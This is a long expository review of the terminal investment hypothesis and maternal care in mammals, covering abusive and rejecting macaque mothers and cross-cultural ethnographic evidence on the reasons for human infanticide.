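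A parent's residual reproductive value is the offspring it can still expect to have. It depends on how long the parent is likely to live and how well it is likely to breed, and it typically falls with age. In 1966 the biologist George Williams predicted that animals would put a larger share of their energy into breeding as this value falls. Clutton-Brock (1984), in *Reproductive effort and terminal investment in iteroparous animals*, developed the idea using deer as his example. His terminal investment hypothesis predicts that in species that breed repeatedly, mothers give more care to their last offspring because they have no later ones to save energy for.

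Suppose, with invented figures, that continuing to nurse through a hard winter raises a deer calf's chance of surviving by 0.3 and the mother's own risk of dying by 0.1. A young mother who can expect four more surviving offspring loses an average of 0.4 of an offspring by taking the risk, so she does better to stop. An old mother who can expect only one more loses 0.1, so she does better to continue. The two choices are equally good for a mother who can expect three more.

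Moyes, Coulson and colleagues write in *Cumulative reproduction and survival costs in female red deer* that successful breeding consistently reduces an animal's condition, fertility and survival to the next season. In the example, both mothers face the same risk, which may not be true of real mothers. If nursing through the winter raised a frail old mother's risk of dying by 0.4, she too would lose more than her calf gained. The prediction also holds mainly in populations of stable size, and it assumes that death rates rise steadily with age. If they rise at only one age, the best level of effort rises before that age and falls after it.

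### Squirrels that give away their territories

*Female red squirrels fit Williams’ hypothesis of increasing reproductive effort* (Descamps, Boutin and colleagues, 2007) tested the prediction with records from the Canadian Yukon for 1988 to 2003. A North American red squirrel takes a territory in its first autumn, stores spruce cones there and rarely moves, so older females do not systematically have more food than younger ones. Females in this population finish growing at age three. Their survival and breeding success decline after that, so the researchers expected reproductive effort to rise from three onwards. They measured effort in seven ways.

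| Measure | Change with the mother's age |
|---|---|
| Breeding in a given year | Rose from about 50% at age 1 to 100% at age 4, then stayed level |
| Trying for a second litter after a successful first one | Rose from none at age 1 to all at age 6 |
| Mother's weight loss from birth to weaning | No clear change |
| Mother's weight loss in late nursing | No change |
| Weight of the litter at birth | No change |
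| Weight of the litter at weaning | Rose by about 100 g up to age 3, then fell by about 90 g between ages 4 and 6 |
| Giving territory to the young at weaning | Rose from just over 40% at age 1 to 80–100% at ages 6 and 7 |

A mother who gives away her territory moves to an empty one nearby. The gift improves her young's survival, and there is no sign that she ends up with a better territory. Descamps and colleagues suggest that old mothers may make their extra effort at weaning because that is when it helps the young most.

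Only the second litters and the gifts of territory increased steadily after age three. Descamps and colleagues conclude from these increases that old females do give more. They attribute the lighter litters at weaning to physical decline, since old mothers lost about as much weight as younger ones but weaned fewer young. This is plausible, but it lets them count the rising measures as support for the hypothesis without counting the falling one against it. The records also contain few repeated measurements of the same female. The figures on second litters come from 70 observations of 69 females in two years with exceptional cone crops, so they compare different females at different ages and can't show that any one squirrel became more willing to breed again.

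### Deer, bison, reindeer and moose

Studies of hoofed mammals give conflicting results. According to Descamps and colleagues, Clutton-Brock found that old red deer were less likely than females in their prime to have a calf, and their calves were lighter at birth. But the old mothers suckled for longer at a time, and more of their calves survived early life. Old bison also calved less often and spent more time nursing. Both findings could mean that old mothers give more to each calf. However, a calf may also suck for longer because its mother's milk comes slowly.

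Reindeer fit the hypothesis less well. In *Age-related reproductive effort*, Weladji, Mysterud and Holand (2002) analysed the weights of 1,956 semi-domestic calves whose mothers' ages and weights were known. Mothers older than seven had clearly lighter calves, even after the researchers allowed for the mothers' weight. They concluded that the terminal investment hypothesis is wrong, or that breeding is harder on older females, or both. The frail deer in the example fits the second possibility.

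Ericsson and colleagues (2001), in *Age-related reproductive effort and senescence in free-ranging moose*, followed radio-collared females of known age in Sweden. In this dense population, litters became smaller from about age 12. They suggested that an old mother may spend more energy on her young but turn less of it into milk or growth. If so, we can't tell from a light litter whether the mother spent less energy or converted it less efficiently. This problem affects much of the research, because half of the 30 mammal studies that Descamps and colleagues found relied at least partly on litter weight.

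### Skill, early deaths and bodily decline

When the young of older mothers do better, it may be because their mothers have become more skilled rather than because they are trying harder. Horses breed more successfully as they age, and in 2000 the zoologist Elissa Cameron and colleagues asked whether this was because older mares had fewer future foals to save energy for or because they were "older and wiser". An experienced mare could do better without using more energy overall, by concentrating her effort when it helps her foal most.

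Older mothers may also be better at keeping others away from their infants. In *Victims of Infanticide and Conspecific Bite Wounding in a Female-Dominant Primate*, Charpentier and Drea (2013) examined 35 years of records from a captive colony of ring-tailed lemurs. Of 237 infants born there, 15 died of bites from other lemurs, and young mothers' infants were the most frequent victims. Charpentier and Drea suspect that young mothers lose infants in aggressive disputes over rank. These deaths are therefore stronger evidence about an older mother's ability to protect an infant than about her willingness to care for it.

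The sample of mothers also changes as animals die, which biologists call selective disappearance. Imagine 100 good mothers, who each raise 80 per cent of their young, and 100 poor ones, who raise 40 per cent. The average is 60 per cent. If a quarter of the good mothers and three quarters of the poor ones die by the age of ten, 75 good mothers and 25 poor ones remain, and the average rises to 70 per cent. Mothers seem to improve with age, although none of them has changed.

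Differences between females can also hide the harm that care does to mothers. *Costs of Reproduction and Terminal Investment by Females in a Semelparous Marsupial* (2011) points out that a female with plenty of food in her home range may give more to all her offspring. If she also lives longer, giving more will seem to do mothers no harm.

Bodily decline, or senescence, has the opposite effect, since it can make an old mother's care look poorer even if she is trying harder. Earlier breeding may cause this decline. In *The rate of senescence in maternal performance increases with early-life fecundity*, Nussey, Kruuk and colleagues found that red deer that had more calves early in life declined faster as mothers.

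Researchers can separate some of these explanations by following the same females throughout their lives. In the imaginary group of 200, each mother's record would stay flat, showing that selective disappearance raised the average. To detect bodily decline, they need to measure both what a mother puts in, such as the time she gives or the weight she loses, and what her young gain. If she puts in as much as before or more, but her young gain less, her body has probably become less efficient.

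Skill and terminal investment are harder to separate, because either could make the same female's young do better as she ages. One test would compare females of the same age who have had different numbers of young. Another would check whether the extra care shortens the mother's life or reduces her later breeding, which would be expected from terminal investment but not from skill alone. According to *Sources of variation in maternal allocation in a long‐lived mammal* (2020), few studies examine how a mother's allocation changes over her lifetime while also considering other causes of variation.

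### Macaques and bighorn sheep followed through life

*The observed pattern and hidden process of female reproductive trajectories* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2021) uses unusually complete records of 673 female rhesus macaques, from maturity to death. The monkeys lived on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico with no natural predators, where staff provide food. The researchers included each female's age at death in their analysis so that the loss of short-lived females would not distort comparisons between ages.

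A female's chance of giving birth in a given year rose until about age six, fell slightly until 17 and then fell fast. The odds of a birth were also about 28 per cent lower in the year before the one in which she died, whatever her age. Females who lived longer were not detectably more fertile at a given age, so selective disappearance explains little of this pattern. Lee and colleagues infer that a female can enter a frail state from which she does not recover. She may then be unable to breed again, even if natural selection would favour it.

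Births measure fertility, though, and a mother who has fewer infants might still care more for each. Lee and colleagues cite *Terminal investment and senescence in rhesus macaques* (Hoffman, Higham and colleagues, 2010) as evidence that older mothers on the island spend more time in contact with their newborns. As of 2021, researchers still needed to test whether individual females increase this contact as they age. Infant deaths rise rapidly once mothers reach their mid-teens, so even if the additional contact is extra care, it does not seem to make up for the mothers' decline.

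*A family history* (2025) reports that in bighorn sheep, older mothers' offspring had shorter lives and older mothers' daughters left fewer young. Long-lived mothers had longer-lived offspring, and they were overrepresented among the old mothers in the sample. When the researchers allowed for this, the harmful effect of a mother's age became slightly stronger. They suggest that breeding may strain older mothers more, or that older mothers may invest less, which would be the opposite of terminal investment.

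### Infection and the dynamic threshold

Because researchers can't assign a mother an age, they instead trigger the body's response to a threat to survival. Most such experiments use an immune challenge, such as an injection of dead bacteria, which provokes the immune system without causing an infection. In one experiment, female house sparrows given a vaccine were more likely than others to lay a replacement clutch, and their nestlings were larger and heavier. That fits terminal investment, but other animals have responded to immune challenges by breeding less.

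The dynamic threshold model, which Duffield and colleagues set out in 2017, allows for both responses. When a threat is mild, an animal does best to reduce its breeding effort and protect its chances of breeding later. As the threat grows, those chances shrink, and beyond some point the animal does better to put all its effort into its present young. An older animal, or one in poor condition, should reach that point at a lower level of threat.

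In the deer example, the threshold was three future offspring. Suppose a mild infection cuts the number of future offspring a mother can expect by a tenth. A young mother drops from 4 to 3.6 and still does better to save herself. A middle-aged mother drops from 3.2 to 2.88, which is below the threshold. A serious illness that halved the young mother's number to 2 would put her below it too.

Foo, Lagisz and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance*, combined the results of 96 papers on 54 species, excluding humans, domestic animals and laboratory strains. On average, immune challenges had no clear effect on reproductive investment. Behaviour, which included mating and parental care, hardly changed, but reproductive output, such as the number of eggs or young, fell by about 9 per cent.

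Old animals that were challenged invested about 18 per cent more than those that were not, whereas challenged young animals invested about 6 per cent less than unchallenged ones. The difference between young and old was statistically significant, but the estimate for old animals was uncertain, ranging from 7 per cent less to 50 per cent more. Only 33 of the 506 results came from old animals, apparently mostly insects, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers used another standard measure of effect size.

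Foo and colleagues also found that individuals differed more from one another after a challenge, as expected if it pushed only some of them past their threshold, but one of their additional analyses did not confirm this. *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment* (2023) reports that in Pacific field crickets, age triggered terminal investment but an immune challenge did not. One mathematical model also suggests that if breeding itself damages the body and so shortens life, most threatened animals would leave more young by reducing their effort, which is the opposite of terminal investment.

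### How well age predicts care

Age does not reliably predict how much care a mammal mother gives. The clearest increase is in red squirrels, where the proportion of mothers who give territory to their young roughly doubles between age one and ages six or seven. But these squirrels do not lose more weight raising their young as they get older. In reindeer and bighorn sheep, the young of old mothers do worse. The direction of the effect varies with the species and with what researchers measure, so no single figure can describe it. Foo and colleagues' figure of 18 per cent cannot be used instead, because it concerns immune challenges and rests mainly on insects.

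The hypothesis may still be right that selection favors giving more with age. A mother's willingness to give could rise while her ability falls, and the care her young receive would then depend on which changed faster. Anyone using a mother's age to predict her care would also need to know her condition.

Human evidence is mixed as well. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making* (2013) cites studies of abortion rates by age in Sweden and pregnancy length in Spain to support the idea that older mothers invest more readily, but describes the evidence on terminal investment as divided. Researchers have also looked for an effect of the mother's age in infanticide among the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay, and in homicide registers. In all such comparisons, older women may also be more likely to have a settled partner, an income or children already, any of which could affect whether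 they keep a baby.

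## Colony records and cross-fostering: abusive and rejecting macaque mothers

How a rhesus macaque mother treats her infant depends on how she was reared, as well as on her age and condition. Most of the evidence comes from one colony, at the field station of the Yerkes (now Emory) National Primate Research Center in Georgia, where more than 1,500 macaques lived in large social groups. The primatologist Dario Maestripieri, and later Mar Sanchez of Emory University, studied mothers there that injured their infants.

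### What observers count as abuse and rejection

In *Maternal Care Patterns and Behavioral Development of Rhesus Macaque Abused Infants*, McCormack, Sanchez and colleagues (2006) compared ten mothers that had abused earlier infants with ten that had not. They counted six acts as abuse: dragging the infant by its tail or leg, crushing it against the ground, throwing it, stepping or sitting on it, pulling out its hair while grooming it, and carrying it at arm's length so it cannot cling. Each act lasts a few seconds, and some cause serious injury or death. Most females never do any of these, so observers can easily identify an abusive mother.

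Rejection means refusing the infant contact or the nipple. The mother holds the infant off with an arm, covers her chest or twists away. Ordinary mothers do this too, so researchers compare rates. Over the first six months, abusive mothers rejected their infants an average of 0.83 times per half hour, compared with 0.19 times for the other mothers.

All ten mothers with a history of abuse abused their new infants, and none of the other mothers did. The researchers watched each mother and infant for 16 hours during the first three months and saw an average of 22 abusive acts per abusive mother. The rate varied from about one act every three hours to more than six an hour. It was highest in the first month, and they saw no abuse after the third month.

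The same mothers also looked after their infants. During those three months they held their infants belly to belly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other mothers, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they cradled or groomed them. Maestripieri, in *Determinants of Infant Abuse and Neglect In Group-Living Macaques*, describes short bouts of abuse between long periods of appropriate care.

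### Abuse runs in families, but abandonment does not

Maestripieri also searched the colony's records, which covered more than 3,000 rhesus macaques and about 400 pigtail macaques over five to seven generations. Mothers abused 5 to 10 per cent of the infants born each year. *Long-Term Effects of Adverse Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function* (McCormack, Bramlett and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate for rhesus macaques, 2 to 5 per cent of mothers. Most abusive mothers abuse one infant after another, so counting mothers instead of infants should make little difference. The estimates may instead differ because they use different criteria or populations.

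Abuse was concentrated in certain maternal lines, particularly among mothers, daughters and sisters. An abusive mother abused successive infants in much the same way and about as often. Mothers abandoned another 1 to 3 per cent of infants shortly after birth. Unlike abuse, abandonment did not run in families, and the mothers responsible were mostly young females that abandoned only one infant, typically their first.

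A daughter might become abusive because she inherited a tendency from her mother or because her mother abused her. Family records cannot separate these explanations, because the mother who passes on her genes usually also raises the daughter.

### The cross-fostering experiment

To separate the effects of inheritance and early experience, Maestripieri (2005), in *Early experience affects the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in rhesus monkeys*, exchanged newborn females between abusive and nonabusive mothers. According to Science News' *Mother Knows Worst*, he moved 14 infants to foster mothers and compared them with 17 that stayed with their own mothers. He followed all 31 until they gave birth, then observed each with her firstborn for three to four months.

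| Birth mother | Rearing mother | Females followed | Became abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Her own, abusive | 8 | 5 |
| Not abusive | Foster, abusive | 8 | 4 |
| Abusive | Foster, not abusive | 6 | 0 |
| Not abusive | Her own, not abusive | 9 | 0 |

Nine of the 16 females reared by abusive mothers became abusive, and none of the other 15 did. If rearing made no difference, the chance that all nine abusive females would be among those 16 is about 1 in 1,800, so the sample is large enough to show that rearing matters. Maestripieri's 2011 slides, *Mechanisms underlying the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in nonhuman primates*, give a total of 32 females, with three of the four groups one animal larger or smaller. These differences are too small to affect this result.

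Maestripieri also concluded that transmission was not genetic, but the sample is too small to support that. Among females with abusive rearing mothers, five of eight became abusive if their birth mother was abusive, and four of eight if she was not. Even seven of eight against three of eight would not have been convincing, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The group of daughters born to abusive mothers and reared by nonabusive ones is also small, with only six females. If 39 per cent of such daughters became abusive, a sample of six would still include no abusive mothers about one time in twenty.

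Seven of the 16 did not abuse their firstborn, so other influences must affect which abused daughters become abusive. Maestripieri reports in his slides that abusive mothers are more likely to carry a short variant of a gene involved in recycling serotonin, and concludes that genetic factors may play a part.

Some mothers must also become abusive without an abusive upbringing. If only abused daughters became abusive, and only nine in 16 of them did, the share of abusive mothers would nearly halve each generation, assuming that abusive mothers had as many daughters as other mothers. A share of 10 per cent would fall below 1 per cent in five generations. To keep it between 5 and 10 per cent, roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the other daughters would have to become abusive. At that rate, a group of 15 such daughters could easily include none who became abusive.

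### How an abusive upbringing might have its effect

One proposed mechanism involves serotonin, which helps restrain impulsive behaviour. Researchers estimate serotonin activity from the level of 5-HIAA, a breakdown product, in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. Maestripieri's slides describe a group of 59 young macaques, 16 of which had foster mothers, whose 5-HIAA was measured every six months up to the age of three. Those whose mothers often rejected them had lower 5-HIAA. The same pattern held among the fostered macaques, so inheritance alone does not explain it. Among abused females, those that became abusive had lower 5-HIAA than those that did not.

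These results suggest that frequent rejection lowers a daughter's serotonin activity, which makes her more impulsive and more likely to abuse her own infant. Maestripieri, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Mother–infant interactions in free-ranging rhesus macaques*, also found lower 5-HIAA in infants whose mothers rejected them more, so the association also occurs outside enclosures. But these infants were not cross-fostered, so they may share genes with their mothers that affect both serotonin and temperament. Raising serotonin activity in rejected daughters and then observing them as mothers would directly test whether low serotonin activity makes them more likely to abuse their infants.

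A second route involves stress hormones. According to the same slides, abuse strongly affected the stress system, whereas rejection strongly affected 5-HIAA. When researchers injected a hormone that triggers the stress response, abused animals released more cortisol than the others at every age tested.

McCormack and colleagues (2025) measured resting cortisol in a later group of 44 macaques, half of which had abusive and rejecting mothers. They had randomly assigned nearly all of them to foster mothers at birth. At 12 months, the maltreated females had higher cortisol than other females, but the males did not differ. The difference had disappeared by 18 months and did not return in adolescence. The 12-month result depends on at most eight maltreated females. The researchers also excluded severely abusive foster mothers for ethical reasons, and worse abuse might have longer-lasting effects.

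Maestripieri's females first gave birth at four or five, so if resting cortisol returns to normal by 18 months, a raised level is unlikely to explain why a mother is abusive years later. Early exposure could still change the brain permanently, and the maltreated animals in the 2025 study remained more anxious and emotionally reactive into adolescence. *Brain white matter microstructure alterations in adolescent rhesus monkeys* compared nine abused adolescents with ten others and links high cortisol in infancy to differences in white matter. *Long-Term Alterations of Glucocorticoid Receptor Expression and CD4+ T Cells* (2025) found changes in a receptor through which cortisol acts, in a sample of 23 adolescents.

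PsyPost's *Childhood maltreatment alters serotonin and dopamine receptor systems in primates study finds* reports that maltreated macaques had fewer available serotonin and dopamine receptors of certain types in adolescence. None of the hormonal or behavioural measurements from early life predicted these differences, which makes it harder to argue for a simple chain from early stress to adult behaviour. To learn whether the receptor differences are linked to abusive mothering, researchers would have to follow maltreated females until they had infants of their own.

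Daughters may also learn abuse by watching their mothers. A daughter that stays in her mother's group can see how her mother treats younger siblings, and according to the slides, the form of abuse tends to differ between maternal lines, as one would expect if daughters copied it. But abuse can also arise without copying. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, rhesus females that had grown up deprived of company neglected or abused their first infants, though they had had little opportunity to see any mothering (Saltzman and Maestripieri, 2011). Researchers could test for copying by moving abused daughters to a new group after their own abuse had stopped but before they could see a sibling abused.

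### Triage or malfunction

A mother practises triage if she withdraws care that does little good or takes too much from her other offspring. This kind of conditional investment should depend on cues such as the infant's quality, and it should save the mother effort or resources. Abuse in this colony does not very clearly follow such cues or save the mother anything.

According to Maestripieri's slides, an infant's sex, birth order and health do not affect its risk of abuse. Abusive mothers start as early as the infant's first day, before it does much that could provoke them, and they abuse adopted infants as often as their own and in similar ways. The risk therefore depends mainly on which mother raises the infant, not on the infant's prospects.

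Abuse also seems to save a mother little effort, since she still does most of the work of raising the infant while harming it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an infant has a 0.8 chance of surviving with ordinary care, and that raising it means its mother has 0.3 fewer later offspring. If she abandons it, she loses the 0.8 but gains the 0.3. If she nurses and carries it but also drags it about, so that its chance falls to 0.7, she loses 0.1 and gains nothing. For a sickly infant with a chance of only 0.2, abandonment would leave her with more expected offspring than ordinary care, but abuse combined with nursing would still leave her with fewer.

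Alternatively, something may have gone wrong in how these mothers respond to stress. In pigtail macaques, abuse often followed a fight in the group or came after another animal seized the infant. Abusive mothers faced no more of these events than other mothers, which suggests that they coped with them less well. Their oestrogen and progesterone levels around the birth were normal, and Maestripieri infers that they do not lack maternal motivation. But those two hormones are only part of what produces maternal behaviour, and the evidence on anxiety is mixed. Earlier studies found abusive mothers more anxious, but McCormack and colleagues found no significant difference between abusive and other mothers in how often they scratched, yawned and shook themselves, which are signs of anxiety.

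Abuse that follows a fight depends on a cue from the surroundings, so this care is conditional in the broad sense. But a response to a cue is triage only if mothers that responded this way left more surviving offspring, and the colony's records contain no evidence that these mothers did.

Rejection is more likely than abuse to be an adaptive response, because refusing milk brings weaning forward and may let the mother conceive sooner. Rejection could have this function in the fourth to sixth months, when mothers were beginning to wean and many were approaching the mating season.

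This explanation fits the abusive mothers less well. They rejected their infants at high rates from the start, when milk matters most to an infant and the mating season is still months away. Their infants also didn't become independent sooner. Abused infants left their mothers less often than other infants did in the first three months, and screamed more throughout the first six. Because the same mothers abused and rejected their infants, we can't tell whether abuse or rejection made the infants cling. Rejection might still benefit mothers that never abuse. To find out, researchers would have to compare such mothers' rates of rejection with the date of their next conception and the survival of both the current infant and the next.

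Abandonment is the behaviour in these records that most resembles conditional investment. The theory predicts that young mothers will give up an infant most readily, and most of the young mothers that abandoned one kept the next. Inexperience explains this pattern just as well. If inexperience is the cause, young first-time mothers that have practised handling other females' infants should abandon their own less often than those that haven't, a difference that conditional investment does not predict.

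### Captive macaques, wild macaques and people

The colony supplied food twice a day, so it can't be used to test whether hungry macaque mothers withdraw care. A wild mother that had to choose between nursing and her own survival might respond to her infant's prospects in ways that these mothers never needed to. Enclosures also keep animals close to rivals they might otherwise avoid, which could make abuse more frequent. Veterinary care may save injured infants that would die in the wild, and so could keep alive more of the daughters that go on to abuse their own infants.

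McCormack and colleagues argue that abuse is not a by-product of captivity, since Maestripieri had seen it in free-ranging rhesus macaques and, with two colleagues, had reported it in primates other than macaques. Those sightings show that abuse happens outside enclosures, but not how often. Observers of wild monkeys and apes have very rarely seen a mother deliberately injure her infant, so the colony's rate of 5 to 10 per cent cannot be assumed to apply to wild macaques.

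Scientists disagree about how far the results apply to people. Maestripieri told Science News that rhesus monkeys are an excellent model of human child abuse, and the psychologist Seth Pollak thought the fostering experiment made a strong case for animal models. The primatologist William Mason replied that it is "seldom possible" to treat monkeys' social behaviour as analogous to people's. A child may suffer abuse for many years and from several people, whereas macaque mothers maltreat their infants mainly in the first three to six months, which McCormack and colleagues equate with the first one to two years of human life. In Maestripieri's slides, 20 to 30 per cent of maltreated children later become abusive parents, compared with just over half of the abused macaques.

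## Ethnography: who is killed and the reasons people give

Unlike macaques, people can say why they gave up an infant, and anthropologists have collected many such explanations. One of the fullest accounts is Kim Hill and Ana Magdalena Hurtado's description of a birth in an Ache camp, reprinted in Quillette. The mother, Pirajugi, had recently married Betapagi, who left with his bow when her labour began. The baby was small and had little hair. No woman offered to hold it, and no man stepped forward to cut the cord. A man named Kuchingi told the others to bury the child, saying it was defective and had no father. He warned Pirajugi that Betapagi would leave her if she kept it. She said nothing. An old woman dug the hole, and women cried softly as the band walked on.

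This death has several possible causes: the baby looked weak, it had no father to support it, and its mother risked losing her husband. It is also unclear who made the decision, because Pirajugi did not object, but everyone around her had just refused to help. Researchers face both difficulties when they compare reasons across many societies.

### Counting reasons in 60 societies

Most comparisons use the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of writing about several hundred societies, indexed by subject. A researcher picks a sample of societies, reads the archive's material on infanticide and notes every circumstance in which an author reports that people kill infants, then sorts the circumstances into categories and counts the societies in each. From Pirajugi's case, the researcher might count the Ache under both "deformed" and "no father".

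The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson used this method in *A sociobiological analysis of human infanticide* (1984). They wanted to know whether people kill infants in the circumstances in which a parent would gain by withholding care. According to Laughlin (1994), in *Pre- and Perinatal Anthropology III*, 39 of their 60 societies practised infanticide, and the reports on 35 gave enough information about the reasons. These were the most common:

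| Reason | Societies, out of 35 | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn deformed or ill | 21 | Poor infant quality |
| Conceived in adultery | 15 | Doubtful paternity |
| Twins | 14 | Inadequate resources |
| Mother unmarried | 14 | Inadequate resources |
| Born too soon after a sibling, or too many children | 11 | Inadequate resources |

Daly and Wilson recorded 112 circumstances altogether, since many societies had more than one. About 87 per cent fit one of the three types of explanation. The rarer circumstances in the inadequate resources category included economic hardship and having no man to support the mother.

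About 15 circumstances fit none of the three categories, and other ethnographies also contain reasons that are hard to classify. Laughlin cites Gillian Cowlishaw's argument that women in some Aboriginal Australian groups killed babies to spite men in authority. Among the Hagen of New Guinea, women's reasons for abortion or infanticide included anger at a husband, fear of labour pain and a wish to avoid the sexual abstinence expected after a birth. A theorist could count anger at a husband as a lack of support, but if the categories are that broad, a high proportion of matches is weaker evidence for the theory.

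An earlier survey by Whiting and colleagues had similar results. It found adequate evidence of infanticide in 84 societies, and enough evidence about motives in 72 of them. In 36 per cent of the 72, people killed infants born too close to an older sibling. Daly and Wilson's figure for close births and large families combined is 31 per cent. But both surveys used the same archive, so they may share its errors.

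Like the share of mammal species in which females kill young, these figures don't show how often the killings happened. To test the theory, researchers also need to know how many infants born in the same circumstances were kept.

Gary Granzberg's study of twins allows a partial comparison because it included societies that let both twins live. Of 70 societies, 18 killed twins, and in 16 of those 18 a mother who tried to raise both would have faced serious material and social hardship. Laughlin does not say in how many of the other 52 mothers of twins would have faced the same hardship. If they would have in 46, the proportions would be almost equal, and hardship would not explain why some societies killed twins and others did not.

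### Whose interests a killing serves

Doubtful paternity is a puzzling reason for a mother to kill, since her child carries half her genes whoever the father is. But her husband gains no descendants by raising another man's child. If he would leave or stop bringing food, she might have more surviving children by giving this one up. Kuchingi warned Pirajugi about this.

Chagnon and colleagues, whom Laughlin cites, reported that among the Yanomami the woman usually decided whether to kill a baby. Her husband seemed to have influence only when he seriously doubted that the child was his, as one would expect if killings over doubted paternity served his interests more than hers. Among the Netsilik Inuit of the Canadian Arctic, by contrast, the husband or an older relative often decided. A killing that others impose on a mother is poor evidence that her own care was conditional, even if a coder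 records it under the same reason as one she chose.

Some anthropologists explained infanticide as a way for a group to keep its numbers within its food supply. The Tapirapé of Brazil seem to fit this explanation. Until 1954 they allowed a woman no more than three living children, and no more than two of the same sex, based on how much food they thought was available. But a woman who ignored such a limit would usually leave more descendants than her neighbours, who would bear part of the burden. Hrdy and Hausfater argue that selection could favour restraint for the group's sake only in isolated populations with little migration and frequent extinctions. They expect population control to be mostly a side effect of behaviour that benefits individual parents. The Tapirapé rule could have persisted because it benefited the group, because it benefited individual parents, or because neighbours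 enforced it.

### The Ayoreo, the Ache and the !Kung

Birth histories are better evidence than general rules because an anthropologist who asks each woman about every child she has borne can compare the infants that people killed with those they kept.

Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy collected such histories from the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay, living with them for six months before interviewing women. The women worried over sick babies and were delighted when visitors praised healthy ones. Young Ayoreo women often had several short-lived relationships before a lasting marriage, and newborns whose mothers lacked a committed husband were at particular risk of being killed. Brewis reports in *Anthropological Perspectives on Infanticide* that the two concluded infanticide was best understood as serving individuals, not the population.

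Younger Ayoreo mothers killed a larger share of their newborns than older mothers did, as the theory predicts. But the younger mothers were also less likely to have a settled husband, so the pattern might have nothing to do with their remaining years of fertility. If young and old mothers with equally stable marriages killed similar shares of their newborns, lack of a husband's support would explain the killings better than the mother's age.

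The Ache killed older children as well as newborns. Quillette reports that they commonly killed infants who were ill, deformed, fatherless or orphaned, and that girls were victims more often than boys. Hill and Hurtado's cases include orphans well past infancy, some of whom were buried with a dead parent. When a mother has died, the people who decide what happens to her child are less closely related to it, or unrelated. Hamilton's rule predicts that they will do less for the child, so an orphan's death is weak evidence about how mothers behave.

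A child with a living mother could also be at greater risk after its father died. Kim Hill and Hillard Kaplan found that 43 per cent of Ache children raised by their mother and a stepfather died before age 15, compared with 19 per cent of those raised by both parents. These figures include deaths from illness and accidents, and losing a father also meant losing a hunter, so the difference does not show how many children were killed or neglected.

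Infanticide was much rarer among the !Kung, Nisa's people. The demographer Nancy Howell recorded 6 cases in 500 births, or 1.2 per cent. Some women may have concealed a killing, but even if Howell heard about only a quarter of the cases, the true rate would be below 5 per cent. !Kung mothers nursed for years, and their births were typically about four years apart, so a mother seldom had a newborn and a nursing toddler at once. !Kung mothers may therefore have killed fewer infants than Ache mothers because they were in this difficult position less often, not because they were more willing to raise an infant when they were in it.

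The Mardudjara of Australia also rarely killed infants. Laughlin reports that they did so only in extreme need, when a baby was deformed, when it came too soon after the last one, or when its mother was too weak to care for it. Those reasons closely match the ones in societies where infanticide was common, so similar reasons can accompany very different rates of killing.

### Ill omens

In some societies, people say they kill an infant because it is dangerous, not because they cannot raise it. The Bariba of Benin took certain features of a baby or its birth as signs of witchcraft, and an elder might beat such a baby to death. The fear is for other people and does not seem to concern the infant's prospects.

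Catherine Hill and Helen Ball argued in *Abnormal Births and Other "Ill Omens"* (1996) that many features people treat as omens also indicate a medical risk. Parents who acted on the belief would then have given up infants who were less likely than average to survive. The custom would have this effect even if nobody knew about the risk. In the terms used for animal behaviour, fear of witchcraft would be the proximate explanation, and saving parental care would be part of the ultimate one.

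Some omens fit this argument much better than others. The table lists the Bariba signs from Laughlin, and signs from Quillette for the Beng of West Africa and the Lengua of Paraguay, alongside what doctors know about them.

| Omen | People | Link with the infant's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Birth at eight months | Bariba | Strong where there is no medical care |
| Twins | Lengua | Strong; twins are often small and must share milk |
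| Breech birth | Bariba | Real, but much of the danger is in the delivery itself |
| Tooth present at birth | Bariba, Beng | Weak; it can interfere with nursing but is usually harmless |
| Upper teeth appear first | Bariba | None known |
| Baby slides on its stomach at birth | Bariba | None known |
| Walks or talks before the first tooth | Beng | None known |

The Beng practices are the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. A baby who walks before it has a tooth has probably lived for most of a year and survived the most dangerous months. Its mother has already carried it through pregnancy and nursed it for many months, and it may need no more care than any other child. The hypothesis predicts that she would be very reluctant to give it up. The Beng said that the infant's development was a sign that an elder would die early, and that killing the baby would prevent this. If the custom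 served anyone's interests, it more likely served the elders' than the parents'.

The killing of twins is also harder to explain than it seems. Wilfrid Barbrooke Grubb, a missionary among the Lengua, thought their fear of twins had a basis in fact, since a woman who was always on the move would struggle to carry and feed two babies. But he also wrote that they generally killed both. A mother who cannot raise two infants would do better to keep the stronger one, as Yanomami women sometimes did, because killing both wastes the whole pregnancy. Hill and Ball's hypothesis can explain why people came to fear twin births, but not why they would kill a twin that its mother could have raised.

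Counting the omens that fit is also a poor test, because unusual births are riskier on average than ordinary ones, so even a random list of oddities would include some dangerous ones. A fair test would ask doctors to rate the risk of many unusual features without knowing which ones any society feared. Hill and Ball's account would gain support if the feared features were clearly riskier than those that people ignored. The Ache dislike of hairless babies would be useful to include because many healthy babies have little hair, although Pirajugi's baby was also small.

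Private births complicate the test further. Brewis, citing research on the Ayoreo and the Bariba, observes that a woman who gives birth alone, or nearly so, has more freedom to decide whether her baby counts as defective. A mother who wants her baby can keep quiet about a breech birth. So the omens that lead to a death may partly be the ones that other people saw or that the mother chose to mention.

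### Killing daughters

A preference for sons differs from these other reasons because a healthy girl may need no more care than her brother and be just as likely to survive. The preference depends on what the family expects a son or daughter to bring it later. The circumstances of human infanticide that Hrdy and Hausfater list include economic arrangements that make one sex costlier to raise, or less able to acquire wealth or have children.

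Quillette reports that the explorer Knud Rasmussen asked Netsilik parents about 96 births and recorded that 38 girls had died by infanticide. If about half the babies were girls, parents had killed roughly four in five of their daughters. The Netsilik depended almost entirely on men's hunting and fishing for food, and Rasmussen blamed the harshness of their lives. Laughlin mentions other explanations, including the belief that women were an economic burden and men's wish to assert their authority over the household.

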